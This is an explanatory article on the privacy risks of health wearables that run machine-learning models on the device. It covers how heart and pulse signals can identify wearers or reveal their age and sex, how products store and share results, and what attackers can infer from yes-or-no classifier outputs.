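# Privacy risks of on-device machine learning in health-monitoring wearables

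## What happens when a wearable classifies body signals itself?

A health-monitoring wearable is a watch, ring, patch or headband that measures its wearer's body, often for days or weeks at a stretch. These measurements, called biosignals, are recordings over time of the heart's electrical activity, pulse, movement or brain activity. Many wearables only record biosignals and leave the analysis to a phone or a remote server. Others run a trained machine-learning model themselves, which engineers call on-device inference. When the model runs on a microcontroller, a cheap one-chip computer with very little memory and power, this is called TinyML.

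Local processing protects recordings from theft from a server by keeping them on the device, but it still leaves a good deal exposed. The device produces results about its wearer and contains a model built from other people's recordings, and strangers can buy it, find it or take it apart. *TechSonar 2025* (2024), a foresight report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), includes on-device AI among its six trends, and its foreword refers to impacts "both positive and negative".

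Four kinds of signal matter most here. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A photoplethysmogram (PPG) uses light to record blood volume under the skin, and most watches and rings use it to track the pulse. Accelerometers and gyroscopes record motion, from which software works out steps, posture and gait. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head, and one use in wearables is detecting seizures.

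### One heartbeat, from electrode to screen

In *Real-Time Cardiac Arrhythmia Classification Using TinyML on Ultra-Low-Cost Microcontrollers* (2026), Zambrano-de la Torre, Guzman-Alfaro and colleagues showed that an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist's circuit board, can run the whole process, from measuring the heart's electrical signal to classifying its rhythm. Their hardware cost under 25 dollars. Electrodes carry the tiny voltage at the skin to an amplifier chip, which strengthens it and filters out frequencies below 0.5 and above 40 hertz, where breathing, muscle activity and mains electricity interfere with the signal. A converter then measures the voltage about 360 times a second.

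Each heartbeat has one tall spike, the R peak. The program finds it and takes 125 measurements on either side, which gives 250 numbers covering about 0.7 seconds. It rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then feeds them into a small neural network with about 18,500 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network assigns one of three labels: a normal beat, an abnormal beat from the heart's lower chambers, or an abnormal beat from above them. This takes about 200 milliseconds, and a small screen then shows the label beside the heart rate. The device never needs a network connection.

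The 97.6% accuracy figure deserves less weight than the engineering. It comes from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a standard collection of recordings from 47 people, and beats from the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. This overlap may have raised the network's score. Zambrano-de la Torre and colleagues acknowledge this, and their trial on 35 healthy volunteers tested only whether the hardware worked.

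A commercial product adds steps to basic classification. Movement and poor skin contact spoil much of what a wrist sensor records, so most pipelines need to check whether a window of data is usable before classifying it, as Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba explain in their review *From Biosignals to Bedside* (2026). Windows often overlap so that results arrive more often than once per window, and a device may raise an alert only after several suspicious windows in a row.

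Apple's hypertension feature analyses data over a much longer period. According to Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025), the watch records 60 seconds of PPG roughly every two hours and keeps the recording only if its accelerometer shows that the wearer was sitting still. The algorithm evaluates 30 days at a time, so each notification is based on at most about 360 minutes of pulse signal. A neural network first summarises each recording as a list of numbers, called an embedding, from which further processing estimates the risk of hypertension.

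Most classifiers compute a score before they give a label. In *ArrythML* (2026), Nagarajan and Polachan trained a network to compress and reconstruct normal heartbeats, expecting it to reconstruct abnormal ones badly. The device measures the reconstruction error and compares it with a threshold θ = μ + σ, where μ is the average error on normal beats and σ is the standard deviation of those errors. The user needs only the label "normal" or "abnormal", but the device has also computed how abnormal the beat was. Much of the privacy risk depends on which of these a product stores or sends.

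### How small the model has to be

*TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a Samsung Galaxy S24 phone with microcontroller boards. The phone has 8 gigabytes of working memory and a 3.2-gigahertz processor, while one of the boards has 640 kilobytes and runs at 120 megahertz. The board's clock is about 27 times slower, but its memory is about 13,000 times smaller, and memory usually determines which models fit.

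Designers therefore store the model's numbers in fewer bits, typically eight instead of 32. This is quantisation. Nagarajan and Polachan's network makes a convenient worked example. It takes a heartbeat of 300 numbers and passes it through six layers of 300, 128, 32, 32, 128 and 300 units. Every unit has one weight for each of its inputs plus one extra number, the bias. The first layer thus has 300 × 300 + 300 = 90,300 parameters, and all six together have 176,936. Storage is parameters times bits, divided by eight to give bytes:

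- at 32 bits, 176,936 × 32 ÷ 8 = 707,744 bytes, or 691 kilobytes at 1,024 bytes each
- at 8 bits, 176,936 × 8 ÷ 8 = 176,936 bytes, or 173 kilobytes

Nagarajan and Polachan report file sizes of 691 kilobytes before quantisation and 180.1 kilobytes after. The quantised file is slightly more than a quarter of the original size, presumably because it also stores scaling factors and other bookkeeping data. The Arduino project would have been impossible without quantisation, because 18,500 parameters at 32 bits each would take 74,000 bytes and the chip has 32 kilobytes of permanent storage.

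Rounding a model's numbers, known as quantisation, reduces accuracy somewhat. Nagarajan and Polachan's model caught 94% of abnormal beats before quantisation and 85% after, though the two versions appear to have been tested on different sets of beats, so the size of the loss is uncertain. On the Arduino the loss was under one percentage point. The gains in speed and energy can be much larger. Oloko-Oba and colleagues cite a detector for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm disorder, in which quantisation cut storage from 40 to 20 kilobytes, the time per result from about 4.8 seconds to 0.6, and energy use almost eightfold.

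The arrhythmia classifier in *ECG-LDC* (Tran, Tran and Do, 2026) occupies only 3.86 kilobytes. A smaller model can be slower, though. Nagarajan and Polachan also built a 42.3-kilobyte version of their model with a different layer type, and it took 71 milliseconds per heartbeat, compared with 9 for the larger version. The surrounding software also takes up space. Their complete firmware, which could load either model, filled 744 kilobytes of storage and 218 kilobytes of working memory.

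Energy use is the remaining limit. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection on the Embedded Edge* (Akbari, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks for a common irregular heart rhythm in the intervals between 40 heartbeats. It has 17,561 parameters and needs 143 milliseconds and about 3.5 millijoules per result. Running it once per beat at 70 beats a minute would use roughly 356 joules a day, or a tenth of a watt-hour. A consumer watch can use less time and energy per result. *Synheart Emotion* (2025), which describes software for guessing emotions from heartbeat intervals, reports 4.5 milliseconds and 95 microjoules on an Apple Watch Ultra 2, averaged over only 24 runs.

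### On the wearable, on the phone or in the cloud

A wearable can filter signals, check their quality and classify them itself, using its radio only for alerts and short summaries. Alternatively, it can collect and lightly prepare the data while the paired phone runs a heavier model. In a cloud design, the readings go to a company's servers, which send back the result. *Big Data, Machine Learning, and Personalization in Health Systems* (Canali, Falcetta and colleagues, 2025) describes glucose monitors of this last kind, which send the wearer's readings to the cloud continuously for as long as the device is in use.

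Products mix these arrangements, and "local" can obscure which one is in use. Oloko-Oba and colleagues count the phone as part of the edge, their term for computing near the body. *Synheart Emotion* promises that biometric data "never leaves the user's device", yet its performance test used two devices, a watch and an iPhone, linked by radio. A model that runs on the device may also be trained elsewhere. Akbari and colleagues train theirs in the cloud and plan to send updates from there to the device.

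There is still a good privacy case for classifying signals on the wearable, because doing so can reduce how much data it transmits. An ECG recorded at 360 two-byte measurements a second produces about 62 megabytes a day, and a nearby attacker could try to capture any of it sent by radio. Encryption helps, but Nagarajan and Polachan note that it takes energy and time on a small device. Elhanashi and Saponara (2026), in *Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems*, cite a survey in which several common protocols for connected medical devices, including certain Bluetooth profiles, lacked adequate built-in encryption. In Akbari and colleagues' design, the radio stays off until the model detects an irregular rhythm, so the device transmits nothing if the wearer's rhythm stays normal and the model raises no false alarm.

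Local processing can also remove the need for a central store of raw signals. A thief could steal a million people's heart recordings from a single server, and the server's owner may be tempted to reuse them. Canali and colleagues list profiling and advertising among the reuses that worry critics of cloud health services. If the recordings stay on each person's device, there is no central collection to steal or reuse. Finally, the device works without a connection, which is why Zambrano-de la Torre and colleagues had rural clinics in Mexico in mind.

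How much on-device classification protects privacy depends on what "privacy-preserving" means, and engineers tend to use the phrase narrowly. Oloko-Oba and colleagues explicitly use it to mean the practical advantage of sending less raw signal. Akbari and colleagues measured accuracy, time and energy, and inferred the privacy benefit from the radio being off. Keeping the radio off protects against eavesdroppers and server breaches, but not against someone who holds the device or reads its results.

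### Whose interests, and against whom

Wearers want control over their signals and over whatever others could conclude from them. The case for local processing is a case about wearers.

Wearables that classify body signals also raise privacy risks for the people whose recordings trained the model, most of whom will never wear the device. Apple (2025) developed its hypertension notifications with data from studies totalling more than 100,000 participants. Running a model locally does not protect these people and may put them at greater risk, because every buyer receives a copy of the model, whereas a company can keep a cloud model on its own servers. Huckelberry and colleagues warn that a model's weights may encode sensitive data, and under some conditions an attacker can work out whether a given person's data was in the training set, which is called membership inference. For devices that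 read brain signals, *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) argues that a leaked model may indirectly expose neural features and the data behind the model, in addition to the loss of intellectual property.

Manufacturers want to keep competitors from copying models that were expensive to make, which can put them at odds with their own customers. *Amulet* (2025), a system for protecting models on devices, treats the device's user as the adversary. It leaves the privacy of the user's data out of scope, on the grounds that the data belongs to the device's owner and stays on the device. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a device as protected even if the protection covered only the model and not the wearer's data.

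Canali and colleagues distinguish models trained on many people's records from personalised models, which learn only from the wearer they monitor. Anyone who steals a personalised model has something derived entirely from that wearer's body signals.

Who might attack, and how much they can see, varies a great deal:

| Possible attacker | Way in | What is visible to them |
|---|---|---|
| Thief or finder of the device | Physical possession, with no time limit | Results and signals still in storage, if the lock fails; the model, if they can read the chip; physical traces of the computation |
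| Another app on the phone or watch | Permissions from the wearer, or flaws in the operating system | Health records that the wearer lets it read; sometimes traces of activity on shared hardware |
| Manufacturer | Its own software, updates and user accounts | The model in full; everything the device uploads |
| Data buyer | Purchase from an app or company that collects results | Labels, scores and summaries, usually for many people and without any device |
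| Employer or partner | The wearer's screen, a shared account, a workplace health scheme | Notifications and histories, which they can combine with what they already know about the person |

The manufacturer is unusual because its access to the data can change. Software that keeps all signals on the device today could upload them after the next update, so a promise of local processing is partly a promise about future behaviour. Employers and partners need no technical skill to learn what the device has detected, because they can read a notification on its screen.

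Researchers classify technical attacks by how much of the model the attacker can see. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs, but can usually choose the inputs. White-box access adds the parameters and internal values; *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on local models, extends the term to full knowledge of the architecture and training method. An attacker can move from black-box to white-box access. For example, Nagarajan and Polachan's model is stored in the chip's firmware as a plain block of bytes, so a thief who copies the chip's storage also gets the parameters. Some developers instead compile the model into machine code, which forces an attacker to reconstruct it from the binary.

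A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that the rest of the device cannot read, even if an attacker controls the operating system. Its protected memory is limited. Many TEEs also support remote attestation, a cryptographic check that lets a remote party confirm which software or model is running inside. *Amulet* uses a TEE to keep attackers from learning more than they could through black-box access. It does not try to stop them from sending the model unlimited inputs and studying the outputs. Smaller wearables may not be able to use a TEE. Huckelberry and colleagues left attacks on TEEs out of their survey because many TinyML devices do not support one.

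## What can a body signal reveal beyond the reason it was recorded?

Akbari and colleagues' atrial fibrillation detector uses only the intervals between heartbeats, but a heart sensor records the full shape of every beat, which depends on the wearer's heart and arteries. Someone who obtains the raw signal, from a stolen watch or through another app, may be able to work out the wearer's identity, sex, approximate age and arterial stiffness.

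### Why a heartbeat can identify someone

In an ECG, each heartbeat appears as a small bump when the heart's upper chambers activate, a tall spike when the lower chambers activate, and a broader wave when the lower chambers recover. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* that the height, width and spacing of these waves depend on the heart's anatomy, the paths the electrical impulse takes through it, and the nerves that regulate its rhythm.

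The shape of each pulse in a PPG signal reflects the heart, the arteries between the heart and the sensor, and the skin under the sensor. In *Exploring Reliable PPG Authentication on Smartwatches in Daily Scenarios*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat the signal as a mixture of a pattern specific to the wearer and variation from sources unrelated to identity, such as arm movement, a shifting strap or changing light.

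A signal can identify someone later only if it stays similar over time. Akalin and Domanska-Akalin (2026), in *Stability and Individuality of ECG Foundation Model Embeddings*, used a portable consumer device to take a 30-second ECG each day from two healthy adults over 20 to 30 days. They ran the recordings through an existing ECG model and compared the embeddings. Each recording was closer to the same person's average than to the other person's. The model's predicted probabilities for various heart findings also separated the two people, though a little less tightly. This is weak evidence because the participants were one man and one woman, and a month is short compared with the years a hospital may keep an ECG.

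### Putting names to anonymous ECGs

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could identify people in public ECG archives. They pooled five archives, with 109 people according to their abstract and 106 according to their table of datasets. Most of these people had heart disease. The largest archive was the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which is also the source of the Arduino classifier's accuracy figure.

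Their imagined attacker holds ECGs with names attached, perhaps from a wearable, a telehealth service or a leaked medical record. The attacker does not know which of these people appear in the anonymous archive, and the archive also contains people who are not on the attacker's list. The attack therefore works in two stages:

1. A neural network, trained on the named ECGs, takes an eight-second stretch of anonymous ECG and computes a probability for every name on the list. The attack picks the most probable name.
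2. If that probability falls below a threshold, the attack labels the recording "unknown" and names nobody.

At the threshold that Wang and colleagues favour, the attack wrongly named 15.6% of the unknown people and missed 12.8% of the people it should have recognised. At the loosest threshold they tried, the figures were 40.5% and 35.8%. The exact rates are hard to rely on because a stricter threshold can only reject more recordings, which should raise the share of missed people, yet that share fell by almost two-thirds.

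The headline accuracy of 85% also needs careful interpretation. Accuracy was at most 74% when the attacker did not know who was in the archive. It reached 86% when the attacker could train on everyone in it, an assumption Wang and colleagues call unrealistic. Accuracy was still 72% when artificial noise was added to the archive, so such noise seems to offer little protection.

A bigger limitation is that Wang and colleagues took the named ECGs from the same archives, using other stretches of the same people's recordings. A real attacker would more likely have a recording from a different device, made months or years earlier. The network may also have learned quirks of each archive's equipment, which would narrow down the names without using the heartbeat itself. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ECGs can tell about a hundred people apart, but it gives no error rate for matching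 a watch's ECG to a hospital's. It also doesn't cover pulse signals (PPG), which Wang and colleagues suggest for future work, along with EEG.

### How well a smartwatch recognises its wearer

Most of the evidence on PPG comes from engineers who want a watch to unlock when it recognises its owner's pulse, but an attacker could use the same methods.

Shao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me by My Pulse*, recorded 26 volunteers with a research smartwatch called the We-Be Band. Their model identified the right person from four seconds of pulse signal 88.11% of the time. It needed only 25 measurements a second, compared with the 75 to 500 typically used in earlier work, although accuracy dropped sharply at 20. Models trained only on people at rest failed when the wearers moved.

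Tang and colleagues set a harder test, closer to an attacker's situation, because their model had not been trained on data from the people it compared. The model received two six-second stretches of signal from a wristband and predicted whether they came from the same person. The paper reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person, and which would be 50% for guessing.

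| Condition | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Wearer still | 6% |
| Ten daily activities, all of the signal | 26% |
| Ten daily activities, only the cleanest quarter of the signal | 3.5% |
| Wearer seated, one day after the first recording | 26.1% |
| Wearer seated, three days after the first recording | 33.2% |

Tang and colleagues also report 5.3% for a two-day gap, but this is probably a misprint, because their other accuracy measure hardly changed between the first day and the second.

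For privacy, the effect of time matters more than the effect of movement. An attacker with days of recordings can discard the ones that movement made noisy, so moving gives a wearer little protection. The drift from day to day is harder to overcome, and it suggests that within days a short pulse recording becomes much less useful for identifying the wearer. Both wrist studies were small, with about 30 people in each test, so these rates are imprecise.

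### One person out of a million

Shao and colleagues' model chose among 26 people whose data it had been trained on. Searching a large database is a different task because almost every comparison is with the wrong person.

Suppose a company holds pulse recordings from a million people, and an attacker has a separate recording of one of them and wants to find that person's entry. Shao and colleagues report a false acceptance rate of 0.48% and a false rejection rate of 11.77%. If those rates held for the whole database, the attacker could expect:

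- false matches: 999,999 × 0.0048 ≈ 4,800
- correct matches: 1 × (1 − 0.1177) ≈ 0.88

Each match would then have about a 1 in 5,400 chance of being the right person. In a group of 26, the same false-match rate of 0.0048 would produce 25 × 0.0048 = 0.12 false matches on average, so there would usually be none.

The real search would probably produce more false matches than the 0.48% rate suggests. That rate seems to depend largely on the group's size, because the model misidentified 11.89% of the recordings and dividing those errors among 25 other people gives about 0.48% each. This is the chance of confusing one member of the group with one particular other member, which may be far lower than the chance that a stranger resembles the target. At Tang and colleagues' best rate for people new to the model, 3.5%, the search would return 35,000 false matches.

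Comparing several stretches of signal would reduce false matches. If errors in different stretches were independent, requiring three matches in a row would cut the 4,800 false matches to about 0.1, and the right person would still pass 69% of the time. The actual number of false matches would be higher because the errors are not independent, and a stranger whose arteries resemble the target's will tend to match repeatedly.

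Outside knowledge can help much more reliably. If the attacker knows that the target works for a firm with 500 employees, and can pick those employees out of the database, the 0.48% rate leaves only two or three false matches, few enough to check by hand. Identification by pulse is therefore a more realistic threat from someone with a short list of candidates, such as an employer or a partner, than from someone searching a whole population.

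### Who has a recording to compare?

An attacker cannot name the owner of an unlabelled pulse trace without another recording of that person that has a name on it. This rules out most strangers, but some organisations do hold such recordings, including hospitals that have taken a patient's ECG, telehealth services, and wearable manufacturers whose accounts tie uploaded signals to names. A leak from any of them would give other people access to the recordings. An attacker can also match two unlabelled recordings to each other, so that a name later found on one identifies both.

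Cameras are another possible source of pulse signals. *PPG as a Bridge* (2026) describes a system that uses a camera to capture one for authentication between devices. The wearer must first approve the recording on the wearable, but an attacker would skip this step. According to the paper, the system may not be accurate enough for security-critical uses. PPG also drifts so much that a camera recording might not identify anyone a few days later.

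A hospital usually has an ECG on file, whereas a watch mostly records PPG, which has a quite different waveform. In *Biosignal Fingerprinting*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 3.4 million pairs of ECG and PPG segments from hospital patients. The training makes the embeddings of one person's recordings similar to each other, whichever sensor they came from, and different from other people's. An attacker who wanted to match watch data to a hospital record would need a model like this. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on diagnosis and on traits such as age, but not on recognising individuals, so how well it would do that is unknown. They call the embeddings privacy-preserving because nobody has to share the raw waveform, but the model can rebuild approximate waveforms from them.

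### Age and the state of the arteries

An attacker can estimate someone's age without any earlier recording of that person by training a model on signals from other people whose ages are known, then applying it to the target's signal.

A pulse recording can be used to estimate vascular age because arteries stiffen as people get older. The pulse wave travels faster through stiff arteries and reflects back more strongly, so the peak of each pulse becomes rounder and the small notch after it fades. In *Vascular age estimation using a consumer wearable sleep tracker*, Yilmaz, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) recorded the pulses of sleeping volunteers with an Oura Ring and a clinical fingertip sensor. Estimates from the ring were nearly as accurate as those from the clinical sensor, with an average error of 7.25 years compared with 6.28.

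Three other studies used recordings from different sources. *Smartwatch Photoplethysmography-Derived Heart Age* (Xie, Gui and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from more than 580,000 people with OPPO devices and tested its model on two separate groups. *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them* (Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used finger recordings from UK Biobank, a large British health study. *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (Brag, 2026) used finger recordings that a Korean hospital made during surgery.

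| Study | Sensor | People | Average error, years | Error from guessing the average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Smartwatch, home blood-pressure group | 1,095 | 4.3 | about 7.6 |
| Xie and colleagues | Smartwatch, arterial-stiffness group | 560 | 5.9 | about 11.7 |
| Yilmaz and colleagues | Oura Ring | 160 | 7.25 | not reported |
| Karpurapu and colleagues | Finger sensor | 170,624 | 5.24 | 6.98 |
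| Brag | Finger sensor during surgery | 906 | 9.28 | 11.91 |

The last column matters because a low error is easy to achieve when the people in a group are close in age. The values for Xie and colleagues are estimates based on the spread of ages in each group, assuming the ages follow a bell curve. By these estimates, the error of their smartwatch model was 40 to 50% lower than that of a blind guess, while the error in the two finger-sensor studies was about 25% lower.

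Apple's researchers report much better results. Miller, Futoma and colleagues (2025), in *A wearable-based aging clock associates with disease and behavior*, used wrist recordings from 213,593 participants to build a model that estimates age. According to Karpurapu and colleagues, its average error was about 2.4 years in healthy people and 3.2 in a general group. They doubt that a pulse signal can be so informative and object that nobody outside Apple can check the result. Their own test can't resolve the question, because UK Biobank has only one finger recording per person, while Apple had many wrist recordings of each participant. The extra recordings may not explain the whole gap, since Xie and colleagues' error fell only from 5.4 to 4.9 years when they averaged 15 recordings per person instead of using one. An error of four to six years from a smartwatch seems well supported, but nobody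 has independently confirmed a much lower one.

Brag's best result came from a general-purpose pulse model whose developers had never trained it to estimate age. Its embeddings contained age information anyway, so a developer who doesn't want it there has to remove it deliberately. Brag also found that heart rate and its variability over ten seconds were almost useless for estimating age, with an error of 11.49 years, which suggests that most of the information is in the pulse's shape. Deleting the waveform may still not be enough to hide age. Brag notes that Apple got within 6.1 years using only heart-rate statistics collected over 30 days.

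These models can also fail badly outside the population they were trained on. Brag tested one trained on data from 212,231 people in UK Biobank. For surgical patients aged 18 to 92, it predicted ages only between 38 and 67. An attacker would need a model suited to the target's device and circumstances.

Even a wrong estimate of someone's age can reveal something about their health. If a model puts their age well above their real age, their arteries may be stiffer than is normal for their years. Xie and colleagues divided people into four groups by the gap between estimated and real age, after adjusting the gap for age. The odds of having hypertension were 4.25 times higher in the top group than in the bottom group. An insurer that knows a customer's date of birth could use the gap as a rough sign of cardiovascular risk, even if the customer had only agreed to have their pulse counted.

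### Sex, and what movement adds

Liu and colleagues' model identified patients' sex with 81.3% accuracy from ten seconds of ECG and PPG. No patient appeared in both the training and test data, but all the recordings came from hospitals rather than wearables.

*TransECG* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025), an ECG study of 87 people, reports a higher figure of 89.9% for sex, the same figure for sorting people into five age groups, and 88.6% for identifying the individual. The similarity of these figures is a reason for caution. The paper reports no overlap between participants in the training and test data, but a model cannot name a person it has never seen, so the identification task must have used the same people in both. If the other two tasks did too, the model could have got each person's sex and age right by recognising them.

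Motion sensors can also reveal the same traits, but less reliably. Gharib, Cascone and Zizi (2026), in *A-GE*, had more than 600 people hold a phone while its accelerometer and gyroscope recorded small hand movements. Their system, which their company designed for online age checks, determined whether someone was at least 16 with up to 93.8% accuracy, and whether someone was at least 21 with about 77% accuracy. Their estimates of exact age from six seconds of movement were off by an average of 8.53 years, and only a third were within five years. They identified sex correctly 72.6% of the time, but predicted handedness barely better than chance.

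Gharib and colleagues tested handheld phones, and a watch on the wrist may detect these movements better or worse. If the result also holds for watches, a manufacturer that deletes heart signals but keeps raw motion data would still have some evidence of each wearer's age and sex.

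## What do a local classifier's outputs reveal about the wearer?

If a watch deleted each recording as soon as its model had classified it, nobody could later use the waveform to identify the wearer or estimate their age, but the classifier's outputs would remain. Some outputs, such as the label "atrial fibrillation", are sensitive in themselves. Others, such as a movement flag, look harmless individually but become informative in sequence. The wearer's exposure depends on who can read these outputs, which varies a lot between products.

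### Where products send their results

According to Apple's *Health Privacy Overview* (2023), the Apple Watch and iPhone themselves compute the metrics in the Health app, including resting heart rate, long-term trends and predictions of menstrual cycles. The watch copies its data to the phone, which can then copy the data to iCloud, Apple's online storage, to keep the wearer's other devices up to date.

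Apple encrypts the iCloud copy end to end, so only the wearer's devices can decrypt it. For this, the wearer needs a passcode, a reasonably recent version of the phone's software and two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Without two-factor authentication, Apple still encrypts the data, but not end to end. This affects few people, since more than 95% of active iCloud users had two-factor authentication in August 2022. Wearers can also turn off the iCloud copy.

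A device that classifies a recording locally can still keep it. In 2022, Apple described its ECG app as giving one of four results: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, atrial fibrillation with a high heart rate, or a poor recording. The app stores this result with the full waveform, the date and time, and any symptoms the wearer enters. The wearer can export all of it as a PDF for a doctor.

Other apps can read Health data if the wearer agrees, with a separate permission for each type of data. An app with permission to read heart rate can read entries from every source, not just its own. If the wearer refuses, the app gets the same empty result as it would if there were no data. Apple designed it this way because the existence of a record can be revealing. An app's developer who learned that someone kept blood glucose readings might guess that they had diabetes, even without seeing any of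 the readings.

Google saves heart rate, sleep stages, steps and active minutes from its Google Health service, formerly the Fitbit app, until users delete the data or leave the service, according to its *FAQs on privacy* (2026). Users who turn on the AI coach give it access to all the health and activity data in their account, including logged or predicted menstrual cycles. Google has committed not to use Fitbit users' health and wellness data for Google Ads. Employers and insurers can offer the devices through an enterprise programme, and wearers may choose to give these organisations access to their data.

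The Oura Ring measures heart rate, temperature and movement and sends the data by Bluetooth to a phone app, which periodically copies it to the company's servers. Oura processes and stores data for its AI features in its cloud. The Mozilla Foundation's *Oura Ring Privacy Review* found no way to use the ring without uploading body data. The Whoop fitness band has a similar design. According to the company's FAQ for researchers (WHOOP, 2023), the strap sends data to the phone over encrypted Bluetooth, and all of the data is stored in Amazon's cloud.

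Oura and Whoop both encrypt data in transit and on their servers. This protects against eavesdroppers and disk thieves, but the companies can still decrypt the data. Anyone who can compel, bribe or break into either company may be able to read it too.

In *Most Smart Watches, Rings, and Bands Lack Basic Transparency Reports*, Klosowski (2026) reviewed ten wearable makers for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group: Amazfit, Apple, Coros, Garmin, Google, Hume, Oura, Polar, Suunto and Whoop. Only Apple offered end-to-end encryption for health data stored online. A handful of Garmin and Polar watches can work without the cloud, but some lose features and cannot sync to a phone app.

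Police and other government bodies can demand any data that a company can read. EFF notes that investigators have already used heart rate and step counts to work out where people were. Only Apple and Google regularly publish figures on these demands. Both promise to notify affected users, as do Whoop and, since June 2026, Oura.

The EFF review is good evidence of what makers promise but not of what their devices transmit, because Klosowski read the published policies and emailed the companies, several of which never replied. Even Apple's protection covers only data inside the Health app, so a wearer who connects Strava or an Oura Ring may create a second copy that the other company can read. Wearers can also share health data and alerts with up to five people they know, which is convenient for families but risky for someone with a controlling partner.

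### What an attacker can learn from a yes-or-no output

*Sensor Privacy as a Spectrum* (Paul, Bovero and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an attacker can infer when a product releases only its model's outputs. It distinguishes the information a channel can carry from the information an attacker extracts. The sensor, its position on the body and the number of possible outputs limit what the channel can carry, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Within that limit, how much an attacker extracts depends on their model and on context, especially whether they see the outputs in order.

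The data are motion signals, not heart signals, from eleven volunteers who wore sensors on both wrists, both ankles and in a front pocket while they walked, jogged, went up and down stairs, sat, stood and lay down. Each sensor chip can run a decision tree only a few levels deep, which labels about a second of movement as "shake" or "no shake". This is a very simple form of on-device inference, on the kind of chip that a wearable might contain.

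Paul and colleagues then trained attack models to identify the activity. Some attacks used only the yes-or-no output, while others also used the raw signal from the gyroscope, the accelerometer or both. In one test, the researchers shuffled short stretches of data so that the attacker could not use their order, and in the other they left the recordings intact. Random guessing among seven activities would be right about 14% of the time.

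| What the attacker sees | Correct, shuffled | Correct, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no output only | 30–35% | 56–67% |
| Output and gyroscope | 50–54% | 82–90% |
| Output and accelerometer | 59–66% | 92–97% |
| Output and both sensors | 65–70% | 97–99% |

The ranges in the shuffled column come from using different lengths of data, from half a second to two seconds, and those in the other column come from giving the attacker different amounts of background information.

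The order of the outputs helps the attacker because activities have rhythms. A person sitting or lying still produces long runs of "no shake", while walking and jogging produce repeating patterns. Restoring the order roughly doubled the attacker's accuracy with the yes-or-no output. At its best, this attack did about as well as one that used shuffled raw signals from both sensors. A developer who removes the raw signals but publishes every output with a timestamp may therefore lose much of the protection gained by removing them.

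Oddly, more background information seemed to lower the attacker's accuracy. With the yes-or-no output, accuracy was 67.2% when the attacker knew only the order, but 56.1% when they also knew the sensor's position and the wearer's body measurements. Extra information cannot make the data less revealing, so the attack models must have used it badly. This is not surprising with only eleven volunteers. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but the gap between shuffled and ordered outputs is large enough to take seriously.

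The attack on the yes-or-no output also transferred well. When Paul and colleagues trained it on data from one part of the body and tested it on another, its accuracy fell only from 67.6% to 66.4%. The accuracy of the attack on raw data from both sensors fell from 98.1% to 77.9%, because an ankle and a pocket move differently. They also trained the yes-or-no attack on public phone recordings, using only the activities that the collections shared. It scored 49 to 53% on the volunteers' data when the phones had been at the waist, and 59 to 63% when they had been in a front pocket. An attacker may therefore not need recordings from the target or from the target's model of device.

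Some movements stayed fairly well hidden. In another public dataset, people wearing a wrist sensor made 21 different gestures. The attacker identified the gesture 26.2% of the time from the yes-or-no output, compared with 4.8% by guessing and 86.2% from both sensors' raw data. Many gestures differ in direction and strength, which the "shake" or "no shake" output does not record.

These percentages do not carry over to heart monitors. A movement flag can change whenever the wearer changes activity, whereas a rhythm label should change only when the heart's rhythm changes or the classifier makes a mistake. Movement flags are also far more frequent than typical health alerts. The effect of combining outputs is more general, and simple counting shows why.

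### Counting what an output can carry

If a wearer is equally likely to be doing any of seven activities and the classifier gives a single yes-or-no output, an attacker can do no better than pick one activity to guess after a "yes" and one to guess after a "no". Those guesses cover at most two of the seven activities, so the attacker can be right at most 2/7 of the time, or 28.6%, however good their model is.

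With two outputs there are four possible patterns (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), so the attacker can have four different guesses and be right up to 4/7 of the time. In general, *k* outputs have 2^*k* patterns, and the ceiling is 2^*k*/7 or 100%, whichever is lower:

- one output: 2/7, or 28.6%
- two outputs: 4/7, or 57.1%
- three outputs: 8/7, so no ceiling below 100%

Three outputs remove the ceiling on the attacker's accuracy in principle, but the attacker can reach 100% only if each activity produces a different pattern. If sitting, standing and lying all produce "no, no, no", the attacker cannot tell them apart, however many such outputs the device releases. The ceiling is useful mainly as a guarantee for products that release a single answer, whereas health monitors keep releasing them.

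Paul and colleagues scored stretches of data rather than single outputs, and one stretch can hold several outputs, so their shuffled results, at 30 to 35%, can be slightly above 2/7. The ceiling for their setting seems to be higher than the roughly 35% they describe. Identifying one of seven equally likely activities takes log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss, and they estimate that the output stream carries 0.7 to 0.8 bits. They then apply Fano's inequality, a standard formula for the best accuracy that a given amount of information allows. With these values, the full inequality gives a limit of about 57 to 60%. The 35% figure is better read as what their attack models achieved, and a better attacker might do more with the same shuffled outputs.

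### A day of rhythm alerts

A watch that checks for an irregular heart rhythm once an hour and logs "yes" or "no" can produce eight different logs in three hours and 2^24, or about 16.8 million, in a day.

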